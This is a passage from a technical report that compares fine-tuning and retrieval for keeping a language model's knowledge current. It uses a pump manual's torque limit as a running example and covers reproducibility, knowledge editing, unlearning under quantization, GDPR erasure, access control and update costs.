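These figures may understate the problem, because Wolfrath and colleagues assumed that a model stays the same until it is retired. A provider may change a model without notice and keep the same name. OpenAI promises not to change a dated version, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, in ways that affect its output, but Angermeir and colleagues note that there is no clear evidence of how well it keeps this promise.

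Synthetic data has the same weakness. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the training text for the EntiGraph experiment described earlier, and Wolfrath and colleagues list its shutdown date as 23 October 2026. Anyone repeating that experiment now needs the original synthetic text or a different generator.

Retiring the answering model does less damage to a retrieval system than to a fine-tuned one. The documents and index remain, so the manufacturer can connect another model and rerun its tests. If the retired model was fine-tuned, the manufacturer loses the knowledge in its weights and has to train a replacement.

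### Rebuilding a retrieval system

The retriever adds its own sources of variation. *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems* (Wang and Tallent, 2025) presents ReproRAG, a test program that measures them one at a time on a public collection of web passages.

They first tested the effect of adding documents. They indexed about 7,920 documents, recorded the top 50 results for each of 100 questions, then added about 1,980 more documents and searched again. About 80% of the original results were still in the top 50, always in the same order relative to each other. Adding a document doesn't change the stored vectors of the others, so it can only push them down the list. The new documents made up a fifth of the enlarged collection and took a fifth of the top 50 places, as one would expect if they were about as relevant as the old ones.

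The search had therefore worked correctly both times, but an engineer can't repeat the first search without the first collection. Index versioning fixes this by keeping a dated copy of the documents and the index for every release. If a technician received a wrong answer in March, the engineer can run the question against the March index.

The choice of embedding model made a larger difference. Wang and Tallent searched the same 5,000 documents with three embedding models, comparing every question with every document to avoid approximation. For the same question, two models shared only 43% to 54% of their top 50 results. The manufacturer can't mix vectors from two embedding models in one index, so changing models means embedding the whole manual again. The manufacturer would also have to repeat every test, because the answering model will often receive different passages. If a provider shuts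 down a hosted embedding model, the old index becomes useless for new questions, because nobody can turn them into matching vectors.

Approximate search, often blamed for unpredictable results, was stable in Wang and Tallent's tests when the random seed was fixed. The methods they tested make random choices when they build an index, such as which vectors to link or where to place the first group centres. With a fixed seed, five separate builds returned the same results in the same order on ordinary processors, on graphics chips and across four connected computers. Storing the vectors with fewer digits moved them only slightly, by a distance of at most about 0.006. All the search tests used a single library, FAISS, so the findings may not apply to hosted databases that rebuild their indexes in the background without a fixed seed.

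Live web search is the hardest part to repeat, because pages change or vanish and the search service can alter its ranking at any time. The choice of search service also affects the results, as the study of changing facts described earlier showed. Engineers who save the full text of every page the model received can rerun the answering step even when they cannot repeat the search.

### The same prompt at temperature zero

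Most chat systems pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt gives different answers. On short tests, this randomness alone can change the result. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the seed for picking tokens. Scores varied by 5 to 15 percentage points. The variation was largest on mathematics tests with 30 and 40 questions, where a single answer is worth 2.5 to 3.3 points.

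An engineer can turn off random sampling by setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable token. *The learner who does not learn* assumes that this makes answers repeatable. That is usually true on a private machine that processes the same inputs in the same batches, but not on a shared server.

Thinking Machines gave a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City.

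The variation came from other users' requests to the server. To save time, a server processes several people's requests together as a batch, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. The fastest way to divide a sum among the chip's cores depends on the batch size. A different division adds the numbers in a different order, which changes the last digits of the result. This rarely matters, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one is ranked first. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so the answers then diverge.

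The fix is to add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For example, the program always splits the attention sum for a text of 1,000 tokens into three parts of 256 tokens and one of 232. The standard method splits it into however many equal parts keep the cores busy. With these changes, all 1,000 answers were identical. The repeatable method was slower, taking 42 seconds for a batch of 1,000 requests on a smaller Qwen model, compared with 26 seconds for the standard one. Thinking Machines had not tried hard to optimise its version, so the gap could shrink.

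Only someone who runs the model can install this fix, so customers of a commercial service have to rely on the provider. In practice, longer answers are more likely to differ between runs. With the right passage in its context, a model gives "35" a probability close to 1, so rounding can't change the answer. This fits the medical exam study described earlier, in which repeated answers almost always agreed. In a two-page explanation of how to rebuild the pump, the wording could differ at hundreds of points. The risk is greater still for an agent, because one different word in a search query can bring back different pages. The manufacturer should therefore log the answer the technician received, since asking again may not reproduce it.

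### When another team repeats a study

A study's conclusion may still hold even when its exact numbers can't be repeated. Iturra Bocaz and Galuščáková (2026), in *A Reproducibility Study of Metacognitive Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, repeated the tests of MetaRAG, a system that checks its own draft answer and searches again if the evidence looks weak. They followed the published set-up as closely as they could, including using GPT-3.5. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one.

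| Test | System | Original study | Repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Retrieval with a single search | 24.6 | 30.8 |
| HotpotQA | MetaRAG | 37.8 | 34.2 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Retrieval with a single search | 18.8 | 28.9 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | MetaRAG | 42.8 | 33.4 |

In the repeat, MetaRAG again beat every rival system on both tests, but its lead over a single search shrank from 13.2 points to 3.4 on the first and from 24.0 to 4.5 on the second. The smaller lead matters when choosing between them because MetaRAG made about 15 model calls per question instead of one, and answering 500 questions cost $37.66 instead of $1.30.

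Iturra Bocaz and Galuščáková list several reasons for the lower scores. OpenAI had updated GPT-3.5 since the original study. The MetaRAG paper did not explain how it combined keyword and embedding search. It also left out the prompts for the rival systems and the 500 questions drawn from each test. Random differences between question samples can explain only part of the drop. Two separate samples of 500 would rarely differ by more than about six points, but MetaRAG lost 9.4 points on the second test.

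The best settings may also change with the model. MetaRAG searches again when its confidence falls below a threshold, and the original study found that 0.4 worked best. In the repeat study, 0.2 worked better and raised the score on the second test from 33.4% to 38.1%.

Studies often can't be repeated because materials are missing. Angermeir and colleagues collected 85 articles on language models from two leading software engineering conferences of 2024. Of the 69 that used OpenAI models, 18 seemed to come with complete code and data. The team could run only five of these. Two of those partly reproduced the published results, and none fully did. The studies concerned programming tasks, so the rate may differ for research on fine-tuning or retrieval, but missing code and changing commercial models are problems there too.

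### What a report should disclose

A report on either fine-tuning or retrieval should give the exact prompts, the temperature, the test questions, every individual answer and the full version of each model. Wolfrath and colleagues compare giving the full version to reporting drug lot numbers in clinical studies. The other details needed to reproduce the results depend on which method was used.

| | Fine-tuning | Retrieval |
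|---|---|---|
| Models | Base model, and the generator of any synthetic data | Answering model, embedding model and any model that reorders passages |
| Knowledge | Training data in the order of use, including synthetic text | Dated copy of the documents and any web pages, with the method of splitting them |
| Settings | Seed, learning rate, number of passes, LoRA rank and adapted layers | Type of index, its seed, number of passages and method of combining searches |
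| Software and hardware | Library and driver versions, type of chip, deterministic mode on or off | Versions of the search library and the answering software, type of chip |
| Results | Score of every training run, from several seeds | Score of every repeated run, with the passages behind each answer |
| Files to keep | Trained weights and the base model, if its licence allows | The index and the documents |

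## What does it take to update or delete the knowledge later?

When the pump manufacturer lowers the torque limit from 40 to 35 newton-metres, updating a retrieval system means replacing the passage that states the limit. The hard part is finding every copy of the old limit, which may also appear in a quick-start guide or a scanned first edition. A model fine-tuned on the first edition may still occasionally answer 40 from its weights despite the new passage, whereas a base model that never saw the manual has not learned the old limit.

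Retrieval can also handle hundreds of thousands of changes. Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, collected 506,035 question-answer pairs from changes to Wikidata, a public database of facts. They gave these in eight batches to five models with 7 to 8 billion weights each. The retrieval system stored the pairs, so it was almost always right when the test repeated a stored question, but it scored 78.6% on reworded ones. Its accuracy on reworded questions about earlier batches fell as the store grew, because there were more irrelevant entries it could retrieve by mistake. Answering took at most twice as long as without retrieval.

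### Retraining or training further

A company with a fine-tuned model can retrain from the base model, continue training the current one, or edit the weights directly. Retraining from the base model removes the 40 cleanly if the new training data, including any synthetic text, no longer contains it. The company also has to repeat its tests on the new model.

Continuing from the current model takes less computation per change, but forgetting accumulates. When Thede and colleagues trained a LoRA further on each batch, it learned roughly the first 100,000 changes well. After that, accuracy declined until it was no better than before any update. Averaging the LoRA weights from before and after each batch kept accuracy stable through all eight batches. Averaging weights did more harm than good in the experiment with invented authors described earlier, so it may not work everywhere.

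### Editing the weights directly

Weight editing, also called model or knowledge editing, tries to change one fact without retraining. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME, which locates where the model stores the fact, then calculates a small change to the weights there.

To locate a fact, researchers ran the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run, they recorded the model's internal vectors. In the second, they added random noise to the words "Space Needle", which usually stopped the model from answering "Seattle". In the third, they kept the noise but restored one recorded vector at a time. If restoring a vector made the model answer "Seattle" again, that vector helped carry the fact.

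Across 1,000 statements, the noise lowered GPT-2 XL's probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. The feed-forward parts of the middle layers were mainly responsible for this recovery, so ROME edits a matrix in one of those parts.

ROME treats this matrix W as a memory that turns a key k, the vector for a subject, into a value v, which leads to the answer. It finds a new value v* that makes the model give the wanted answer, and then sets

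W_new = W + Λ (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*).

C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and the formula uses it to disturb them as little as possible.

Suppose the value is a single number, the limit itself, and W is (10, 30). If the key for the casing bolts is (1, 1), the output is 10 + 30 = 40. Suppose also that C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because other keys use the first entry more. Then C⁻¹k* is (0.25, 1), Λ is −5 / 1.25 = −4, and the change is (−1, −4). The new matrix is (9, 26), which gives 35. Most of the change is to the entry that other facts use less. In a real model, the value is a long vector that makes "35" the likely next token.

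MEMIT, from Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, stores many facts at once. The change to each matrix is

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

MEMIT updates facts by editing a model's weight matrices directly. It calculates the change to a matrix from the inputs (keys) for all the new facts, the differences between the wanted outputs (values) and the current ones, and the existing keys. It spreads the change over several layers so that each changes only a little. After 10,000 simultaneous edits, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, gave the new answer to 96.7% of the edited questions and 89.7% of paraphrases. Its accuracy on unrelated facts fell only from 27.0% to 26.6%.

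### How well edits hold up

Later tests of model editing were much less favourable. The usual test supplies the correct answer's earlier tokens as the model predicts each next one, and cuts the output off at the correct answer's length, but neither happens in real use. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) let the models write freely and had another model judge the answers. On questions the models had originally got wrong, the average success of six editing methods fell from 95.6% under the usual test to 38.9%, even with one edit at a time.

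Many edited models gave the right answer and then kept writing. One model, edited to answer "April 1st" when asked when April Fools' Day ends, wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". After 1,000 successive edits, the average success rate was about 9%. The editing method ROME succeeded on 0.1% of the questions, while a simple form of fine-tuning did best at 40.5%. In Thede and colleagues' experiments, ROME and MEMIT, another editing method, also collapsed within a few hundred updates.

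An edit can also tie an answer to a name regardless of the rest of the sentence. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, changed a model's answer for the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The edited model also completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". On one set of facts, Llama 3 8B edited with MEMIT gave the new answer to 98.2% of the ordinary prompts and 69.4% of the negated ones. But the problem varied a lot with the data, and on another set the nine methods they tested gave the new answer to only 4% to 8% of negated prompts.

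In a second test, the model had to judge whether the edited statement was true. Qwen2.5 7B, edited with MEMIT, produced the new answer 93.4% of the time but judged the statement correctly only 37.3% of the time. So a technician who asks "Is 35 newton-metres the right limit?" might get a no from a model that gives 35 when asked for the number.

### Better ways to make many edits

Part of the collapse comes from making edits one at a time. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that MEMIT and a newer method, AlphaEdit, broke down by about 2,000 sequential edits, although 10,000 edits made together worked. They proved that the size of the edited weights can grow in proportion to the number of edits if each edit ignores the earlier ones. Their method keeps the original weights and a running summary of all edited keys, and uses them to recalculate the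 combined change each time. In theory, this gives the same result as making all the edits at once, and the growth has a fixed limit.

The table shows the method's results on Qwen3-8B, in percent, for two standard collections of facts.

| Facts | Edits | New answer, edited question | New answer, paraphrase | Unrelated answers preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 1,000 | 98.8 | 54.4 | 11.3 |
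| CounterFact | 10,000 | 91.3 | 49.0 | 8.8 |
| ZsRE | 1,000 | 94.8 | 89.1 | 38.2 |
| ZsRE | 10,000 | 90.9 | 84.5 | 37.2 |

Scores on MMLU, a test of general ability, fell by only two or three points between 1,000 and 10,000 edits. But the results in the last column are poor from the start, and the success rate only measures whether the new answer is the most probable one, not whether the model writes a sensible reply.

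Ordinary fine-tuning, done properly, is more competitive than these studies suggested. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) noticed in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* that earlier comparisons had trained the model on one fact until it had memorised that fact and then moved to the next, which overwrote the earlier facts. They instead went through all the facts repeatedly in small groups, and trained only a small part of the model, usually one matrix in one layer.

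After training on 3,000 changes from ZsRE, Llama 3 8B gave 99.0% of the new answers when writing freely, compared with 66.7% for the best specialised editor. Its average on general tests went from 57.3% to 57.0%. With 100,000 changes on a model with 72 billion weights, the method had a 99.8% success rate, but only 57.6% on paraphrases, and the model lost 2.3 points on general tests. Training took less than a second per change on the smaller models. For each new change, the company would add it to the list and train on the whole list again, which is close to ordinary retraining.

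Retrieval is still the baseline that other update methods need to beat. *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (He, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve editing methods with a simple system that stores each change as text and retrieves it when relevant. This system beat the weight-changing methods in every setting. The comparison is older than the improved fine-tuning and the 2026 editing method, so it doesn't show whether they would match it.

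### Deleting a document

To delete a document from a retrieval system, an engineer removes its passages and their vectors. Copies may survive in backups, logs of past answers, and older versions of the index that a company keeps to repeat past tests. Restoring one of those versions would bring the document back.

The dependable way to delete a document's knowledge from a fine-tuned model is to fine-tune the base model again without that document. Machine unlearning is meant to avoid this retraining by adjusting the trained weights to remove chosen knowledge while keeping the model's other abilities.

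Compressing a model can bring back knowledge that unlearning removed. Companies often save memory by storing weights with fewer digits, which is called quantization. If the compressed model can store only multiples of 0.1, a weight of 0.31 becomes 0.3. If unlearning first moves that weight to 0.34, it still becomes 0.3, and the change disappears. According to *QUAIL* (2026), standard unlearning makes many such small changes, and compression brought back more than 80% of the removed knowledge in some settings. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) notes that the usual tests miss this because they run on the uncompressed model straight after unlearning.

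*DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) tested seven methods for making Llama 3 8B forget content. The forgetting held when the model was compressed to 8 bits per weight, but compressing it to 4 bits restored content it had seemed to forget. None of the methods combined thorough forgetting, good general performance and resistance to compression.

Newer methods do better but are still imperfect. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that its method kept the memory of removed text low even after 4-bit compression. The score for remaining knowledge rose by 9.4 points to 28.8 on news articles and fell by 5.4 points to 25.5 on books. An engineer who relies on unlearning should therefore test the compressed model that users will get.

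### Personal data in the weights

The manufacturer might also train its model on service reports that name technicians and customers. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have their personal data erased in certain cases, for example when they withdraw consent and the company has no other legal ground for using the data. The manufacturer can find and delete a person's name if the reports are in an index, but if it trained the model on the reports, it first has to establish whether the model contains personal data at all.

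Regulators have not given a general answer on whether large language models store personal data. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in a discussion paper that they do not. But that December, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), which brings together the EU's national regulators, concluded that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous and that authorities should judge each case separately.

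Enzai's *European Data Protection Board adopts opinion on AI Models* summarises the test for whether a model is anonymous and therefore outside the GDPR. A model passes if it is unlikely that anyone could identify the people whose data helped create it, or extract their data by querying it. A model that gives a customer's name and address when asked would probably fail. A company that had used unlearning to remove those details would still be at risk if they reappeared after the model was compressed.

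The opinion is not binding on companies, but national regulators will probably follow it. If a company trained a model on personal data unlawfully, regulators can fine it, temporarily restrict the processing or order it to erase the data, according to A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*. Regulators may still reach different conclusions in similar cases. Lölfing, in *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, counted 16 uses of "case by case" and 161 of "may" or "might" in the opinion.

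### Who may see what

Some documents should be open only to certain employees. In a retrieval system, each passage can carry a list of the groups allowed to read it, and the retriever searches only the passages open to the person asking. The software should apply this filter before it picks the best passages. If it picks five first and then removes the forbidden ones, a user with few rights may be left with none. When someone changes departments, the company updates that person's rights, and the next search uses the new rights.

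Weights have no such filter, because every user of the model shares them. The developer could train the model to refuse certain questions or put the user's role in the prompt, but a model's refusals are unreliable, as the fine-tuning experiments described earlier show. It is safer to train a separate LoRA for each group of users with the same access rights, but the number of groups can grow quickly. Three restricted collections, such as supplier prices, service reports and warranty disputes, allow eight combinations of rights, and ten collections allow 1,024. The developer could instead train one LoRA per collection and combine them for each user, but in the Amazon experiments accuracy fell sharply when the software averaged several LoRAs.

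### What an update costs

Retrieval costs little to update but adds text to every question, while fine-tuning costs more to update and adds none. If an update costs F in training and testing and the retrieved text adds c to each question, training is cheaper only when the number of questions between updates exceeds

N = F / c.

As a made-up example, say each fine-tuning update costs $500 and retrieval adds 2,000 tokens to each question. At $5 per million tokens, retrieval costs an extra 1 cent per question, so fine-tuning is cheaper only if the model answers more than 500 / 0.01 = 50,000 questions between updates.

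| Questions between updates | Training | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | $500 | $50 |
| 50,000 | $500 | $500 |
| 200,000 | $500 | $2,000 |

If the manufacturer's technicians ask 200 questions on each of 250 working days, they ask 50,000 a year, and training would save money only if the manual changed less than once a year. If replacing and testing passages in the index costs $50 per update, the break-even point falls to 45,000 questions between updates. If instead the price per token falls to a tenth, it rises to 500,000. The manufacturer would also have to train again whenever the provider retired a hosted model, even if the manual had not changed.

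The manufacturer could spread the $500 over more questions by collecting changes and retraining once a quarter. But until the next retraining, the model would still output 40 newton-metres as the limit for tightening the casing bolts, even though tightening them that far cracked the casings.

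## Do fine-tuning and retrieval work better together?

The pump manufacturer could fine-tune a model once and still retrieve the current manual for every question. Common advice for combining the two is to fine-tune for behaviour and retrieve for facts. *T-RAG* (2024), which describes building one combined system, gives an early version of this advice, saying that fine-tuning can match an organisation's style and tone, while retrieval suits knowledge that changes often. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that training should teach a model to use retrieved text well, by citing sources, admitting uncertainty and ignoring irrelevant passages.

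Under this rule, a new torque limit would require updating only the index. The rule depends on the assumptions that training leaves a model's ability to read passages intact and that facts in the weights add nothing once the passage is in the context. Some experiments contradict each assumption.

### An early test on farming questions

Balaguer, Benara and colleagues (2024), in *RAG vs Fine-Tuning*, tested fine-tuning and retrieval together at Microsoft on 573 documents about farming in Washington state, totaling about 2 million tokens. They generated questions from the documents, had Llama 2 13B Chat answer them with retrieval, and fine-tuned models on the questions and answers. They then tested the models on 273 other questions. For each question, GPT-4 listed what a good answer should contain and graded the models' answers against that list. The table shows the scores in percent.

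| Model | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75 | 80 |
| GPT-4, fine-tuned on farming | 81 | 86 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 76 | 75 |
| Vicuna 13B | 72 | 79 |
| Llama 2 13B, fine-tuned on farming | 68 | 77 |

Training alone raised GPT-4's score by 6 points, retrieval alone by 5, and both together by 11. But without retrieval, the Llama 2 model trained on farming did 8 points worse than the chat version, which had only general instruction training. With retrieval it did 2 points better, which is within the margin of error. Balaguer and colleagues don't give a score for Llama 2 before the farming training, so the size of its gain is unknown.

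GPT-4's gain from fine-tuning is also uncertain because the fine-tuned model's score of 81% has a margin of error of 5 points. Most of the facts were not new to GPT-4, since it scored 75% with no help. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (2026) suggests that fine-tuning may partly bring out knowledge a model already has. Fine-tuning raised the share of expected facts in the models' answers by 22 to 25 percentage points, but for GPT-4o mini, precision (the share of stated facts that were right) fell by 11 points. The study did not test retrieval.

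### Training a model to read imperfect passages

Zhang, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *RAFT*, used fine-tuning to make a model better at retrieval itself. They prepared the training data as follows:

1. Take a question and the document that answers it.
2. Add four distractors, which are documents that don't help to answer it.
3. In some of the examples, leave out the right document and keep only distractors.
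4. Have GPT-4 write an answer that reasons step by step and quotes the relevant sentences word for word.
5. Fine-tune the model to produce that answer from the question and the documents.

One example for the pump might contain the passages on the casing, flange and motor bolts. The target answer would quote the sentence about the casing bolts before giving the limit.

The researchers tested Llama 2 7B on biomedical yes-or-no questions (PubMedQA), questions that require combining several facts from Wikipedia (HotpotQA), and three sets of requests for code that loads a suitable model from an online library. The plainly fine-tuned model in the table was trained on questions and answers without documents. Scores are in percent.

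| Test | Base model with retrieval | Plain fine-tuning, no retrieval | Plain fine-tuning with retrieval | RAFT with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | 58.8 | 59.7 | 71.6 | 73.3 |
| HotpotQA | 0.0 | 6.4 | 4.4 | 35.3 |
| Hugging Face | 26.4 | 61.1 | 42.6 | 74.0 |
| Torch Hub | 8.6 | 84.9 | 82.8 | 85.0 |
| TensorFlow Hub | 43.1 | 86.6 | 60.3 | 86.9 |

Adding retrieval to the plainly fine-tuned model lowered its score on four of the five tests, including by 26 points on TensorFlow Hub. Zhang and colleagues suggest this happened because the model had no practice finding answers in a text. RAFT avoided this drop, but on Torch Hub and TensorFlow Hub it did no better than plain fine-tuning without documents. The base model scored very low partly because its answers were in the wrong style. On HotpotQA, GPT-3.5 with retrieval and no extra training scored 41.5%, still higher than RAFT.

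Much of RAFT's advantage came from the written reasoning. Training on answers alone lowered scores on four of the five tests. On Hugging Face, the score dropped from 74.0% to 59.1%, slightly below plain fine-tuning without documents.

Leaving the right document out of some training examples also helped on some question sets. The best share of examples to include it in ranged from 40% to 100%, depending on the question set. Zhang and colleagues say that the examples without it force the model to memorise answers, so RAFT departs from the advice to keep facts out of the weights. This is risky for facts that change. An example that asks for the torque limit, supplies only passages about other bolts, and gives 40 as the answer teaches the model to answer 40 whenever the search fails. It may still do so after the limit drops to 35. The manufacturer could include the right passage in every example,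 or train the model to answer that the documents don't give the limit when the passage is missing.

### Fine-tuning the retriever

Later work also trained the search component. *AccurateRAG* (2025) fine-tuned both the embedding model and Llama 2 7B on RAFT's five tests, and scored substantially higher than the version of RAFT trained without reasoning. *A Comparison of Independent and Joint Fine-tuning Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Lawton, Samuel and colleagues, 2025) compared training the embedding model and the language model separately, together and in two phases. All the strategies improved answers by about the same amount, but the amount of computing they needed differed significantly. The best choice depends on whether the training data marks the right passage for each question, and on whether the engineer has to search for good learning rates.

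Fine-tuning can damage a retriever as well as a model that writes answers. *RAGAL* (2026) describes a technical-support assistant at a government agency that searches both old support tickets and documents. The developers fine-tuned its embedding model on about 4,800 pairs drawn from tickets. The share of ticket searches that returned the right result in the top ten rose from 66.3% to 85.0%, but for documents it fell from 88.1% to 84.9%. The developers noticed this loss only after they built a separate test for documents. They reversed it with a second round of training that added synthetic questions about the documents, and kept the gain on tickets. If the pump manufacturer trains its retriever on technicians' messages, it should also test searches of the manual.

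### Teaching a model to ask which bolts

The advice works best when the trained skill contains no facts about the field. A technician may ask for "the torque limit for the bolts" when the manual lists several kinds. *A Small Model Asks Better* (He, Popa and Danilevsky, 2026) describes small models trained at IBM to notice such questions and ask what the user means. The paper's dataset, ClariEdge, has 3,892 conversations, of which 1,071 end in an ambiguous question and 821 end in one that only looks ambiguous, such as a question about "this division" from a user who has already named the division.

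The researchers used LoRA to fine-tune Granite 4.1, a model with 3 billion weights, and gave larger models written instructions for the same task. The table shows the percentage of 383 test conversations in which each model correctly decided whether to ask.

| Model | Ambiguous | Clear | Clear but looks ambiguous | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 3B, fine-tuned | 91.3 | 99.5 | 96.2 | 96.6 |
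| Granite 4.1 3B, instructions only | 26.9 | 88.0 | 55.7 | 64.8 |
| GPT-4o, instructions only | 48.1 | 90.5 | 92.4 | 79.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, instructions only | 93.3 | 72.5 | 48.1 | 73.1 |

GPT-5.6 Sol asked clarifying questions too often and GPT-4o too rarely. With the retrieved documents in its context, the fine-tuned model made no mistakes on 196 conversations. Its questions to the user also listed 90.7% of the options they should have, compared with 63.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A system can run the same small model before the search, to catch vague questions, and again afterwards, when the passages may show that a question has several possible meanings.

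Part of this lead may come from learning the labellers' conventions. Two of the researchers independently labelled 80 examples and disagreed on four, all among the 20 that only looked ambiguous. The larger models had to follow written rules, while the small one had seen thousands of decisions. But the skill does seem to carry over to other subjects, since a related model kept its lead on banking and telecommunications conversations that were not part of its training. The manufacturer could keep such a model when the torque limit changes, because the model doesn't store the limit.

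### Why training sometimes hurts retrieval and sometimes helps

The evidence conflicts most on whether it helps to both train facts into a model's weights and retrieve them. In an early comparison by Ovadia and colleagues, Mistral with retrieval scored 6.5 percentage points lower after continued pretraining than before it. Buskila found that a medical model gained nothing from retrieval, although the index may have lacked the answers. But when Han and colleagues trained models on hundreds of millions of synthetic tokens, combining that training with retrieval beat retrieval alone every time.

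| Test | Model | Retrieval alone | Training alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Llama 3.1 8B | 65.3 | 68.2 | 69.7 |
| QuALITY | Qwen3 8B | 69.2 | 70.1 | 73.6 |
| LongHealth | Llama 3.1 8B | 70.0 | 71.2 | 80.3 |
| LongHealth | Qwen3 8B | 73.7 | 76.7 | 82.3 |
| FinanceBench | Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0 | 52.6 | 54.3 |
| FinanceBench | Qwen3 8B | 58.8 | 55.5 | 60.2 |

The average gain over retrieval alone was 5.9 points, or 9.1% in relative terms. It was largest on the long medical documents of LongHealth, where Llama gained 10.3 points, or about 41 more correct answers out of 400. The smallest gain, 1.4 points on FinanceBench, is only two questions out of 150.

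The results probably conflict partly because retrieval left more room for improvement in the later study. Each of Ovadia and colleagues' questions came from a single passage, and Mistral with retrieval already answered most of them. In the later study, the documents averaged 6,000 to 16,000 tokens, so the fine-tuned weights could supply information missing from the retrieved extracts.

The training also differed. Mistral had learned very little from a few passes over the original text, so it had little new knowledge to make up for any damage to its reading ability. Han and colleagues' synthetic data was far larger and more varied, and they mixed in 10% ordinary web text to limit forgetting. They also labelled the synthetic text with details such as the story's title or the company's name. In early trials, leaving out these labels lowered accuracy, probably because the model could not connect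 a fact to its source.

RAFT's explanation, a lack of practice with documents, is probably incomplete, because Han and colleagues' method did not include such practice either. But their training answers included short explanations, and Zhang and colleagues found that training on bare answers can make a model overfit. None of these studies varied the factors one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most.

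### How much to learn and how much to look up

Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied the same trade-off in pretraining in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*. They trained models of six sizes, from 30 million to 3 billion weights, on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. They built indexes of different sizes, either from web text the models had not seen or from the models' own pretraining text. Each model answered questions from nine tests with the five best retrieved passages in its context.

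The researchers fitted this formula to the loss on the correct answers:

L(N, D, R) = P(N, D) − C · (N/10⁹)^(−δ) · (D/10N)^(−ζ) · log(1 + ηR/10⁹).

N is the number of weights, D the number of pretraining tokens and R the number of tokens in the index. P(N, D) is the loss without retrieval, and the rest is the gain from retrieval. The constants C, δ, ζ and η are fitted separately for each test. If δ is positive, smaller models gain more, and if ζ is positive, models with less pretraining per weight gain more. Both were positive on seven of the nine tests. On one set of school science questions δ was 0.47, so a model a tenth of the size, with the same pretraining per weight, would gain about 10^0.47 ≈ 3 times as much.

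The pattern reversed when Singh and colleagues measured accuracy on multiple-choice tests, where larger and more thoroughly pretrained models generally gained more. Suppose a passage raises the probability of the right answer, "35", from 0.01 to 0.05 in a small model, but also raises "40" from 0.02 to 0.10. The loss on the right answer falls, but the model still chooses 40. Accuracy is the more useful measure for a system that has to give the right limit.

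A small index supplied most of the benefit. In the median case, an index with one token per weight gave 91% of the largest gain observed with indexes up to 20 times larger. Retrieval also helped when the index held the model's own pretraining text. For models with at least 728 million weights, such an index gave 72% to 92% of the gain from an index of unseen text. This fits the results of Han and colleagues, whose models also retrieved from documents they had trained on.

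The researchers also estimated how much pretraining an index could replace. Above about five pretraining tokens per weight, a token in the index helped more than an additional pretraining token. This is partly because further pretraining helps little at that stage, and the absolute gain from retrieval had largely levelled off at 3 billion weights. The study used one fixed retriever and general web text. For a private manual, whether the index contains the right sentence matters much more than how many tokens it holds.

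### Passing knowledge as vectors

Some methods supply knowledge as vectors, without changing the answering model's weights or giving it passages to read. In *Generation-Augmented Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) first train a small model with 1.7 billion weights on a field's documents, then on questions and answers. For each question, the small model writes background text. The software condenses the small model's internal vectors for that text into four vectors, and a trained component converts them into the form that a larger model, Qwen3-8B, uses for its input tokens. Qwen3-8B answers from the question and these four vectors, and its weights never change.

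In tests on catalytic materials, GPT-4o gave the new method's answers an average grade of 8.40, against 7.92 for LoRA and 6.75 for retrieval. On vaccine adjuvants, substances that strengthen the immune response, the grades were 7.19, 6.72 and 6.04. The new method kept accuracy on general questions at about 42%, whereas LoRA lowered it to 37.7%. Retrieval added an average of 666 tokens to each question on adjuvants, while the new method added four. However, the comparison favours the trained methods because they learned from question-answer pairs from the same collections as the test questions, which would also have taught them how the expected answers are worded.

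This makes answers harder to trace, because the larger model never receives a sentence that an inspector could read. Li and colleagues can display the small model's background text, but the small model generates that text from its weights and cites no document. An engineer who wants to check an answer of 40 newton-metres has to search the training data, as with ordinary fine-tuning. Updating the knowledge also requires training the small model again.

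Cartridges, the 2025 method that did well in the Amazon experiments described earlier, keeps a closer link to the source. It trains a separate cache for each document, so a log can record which cache the system loaded, and an engineer can delete or replace one without touching the others. But a cache also consists of numbers, with no page or sentence to cite, so the technician would have to open the manual to check whether the limit really is 35.
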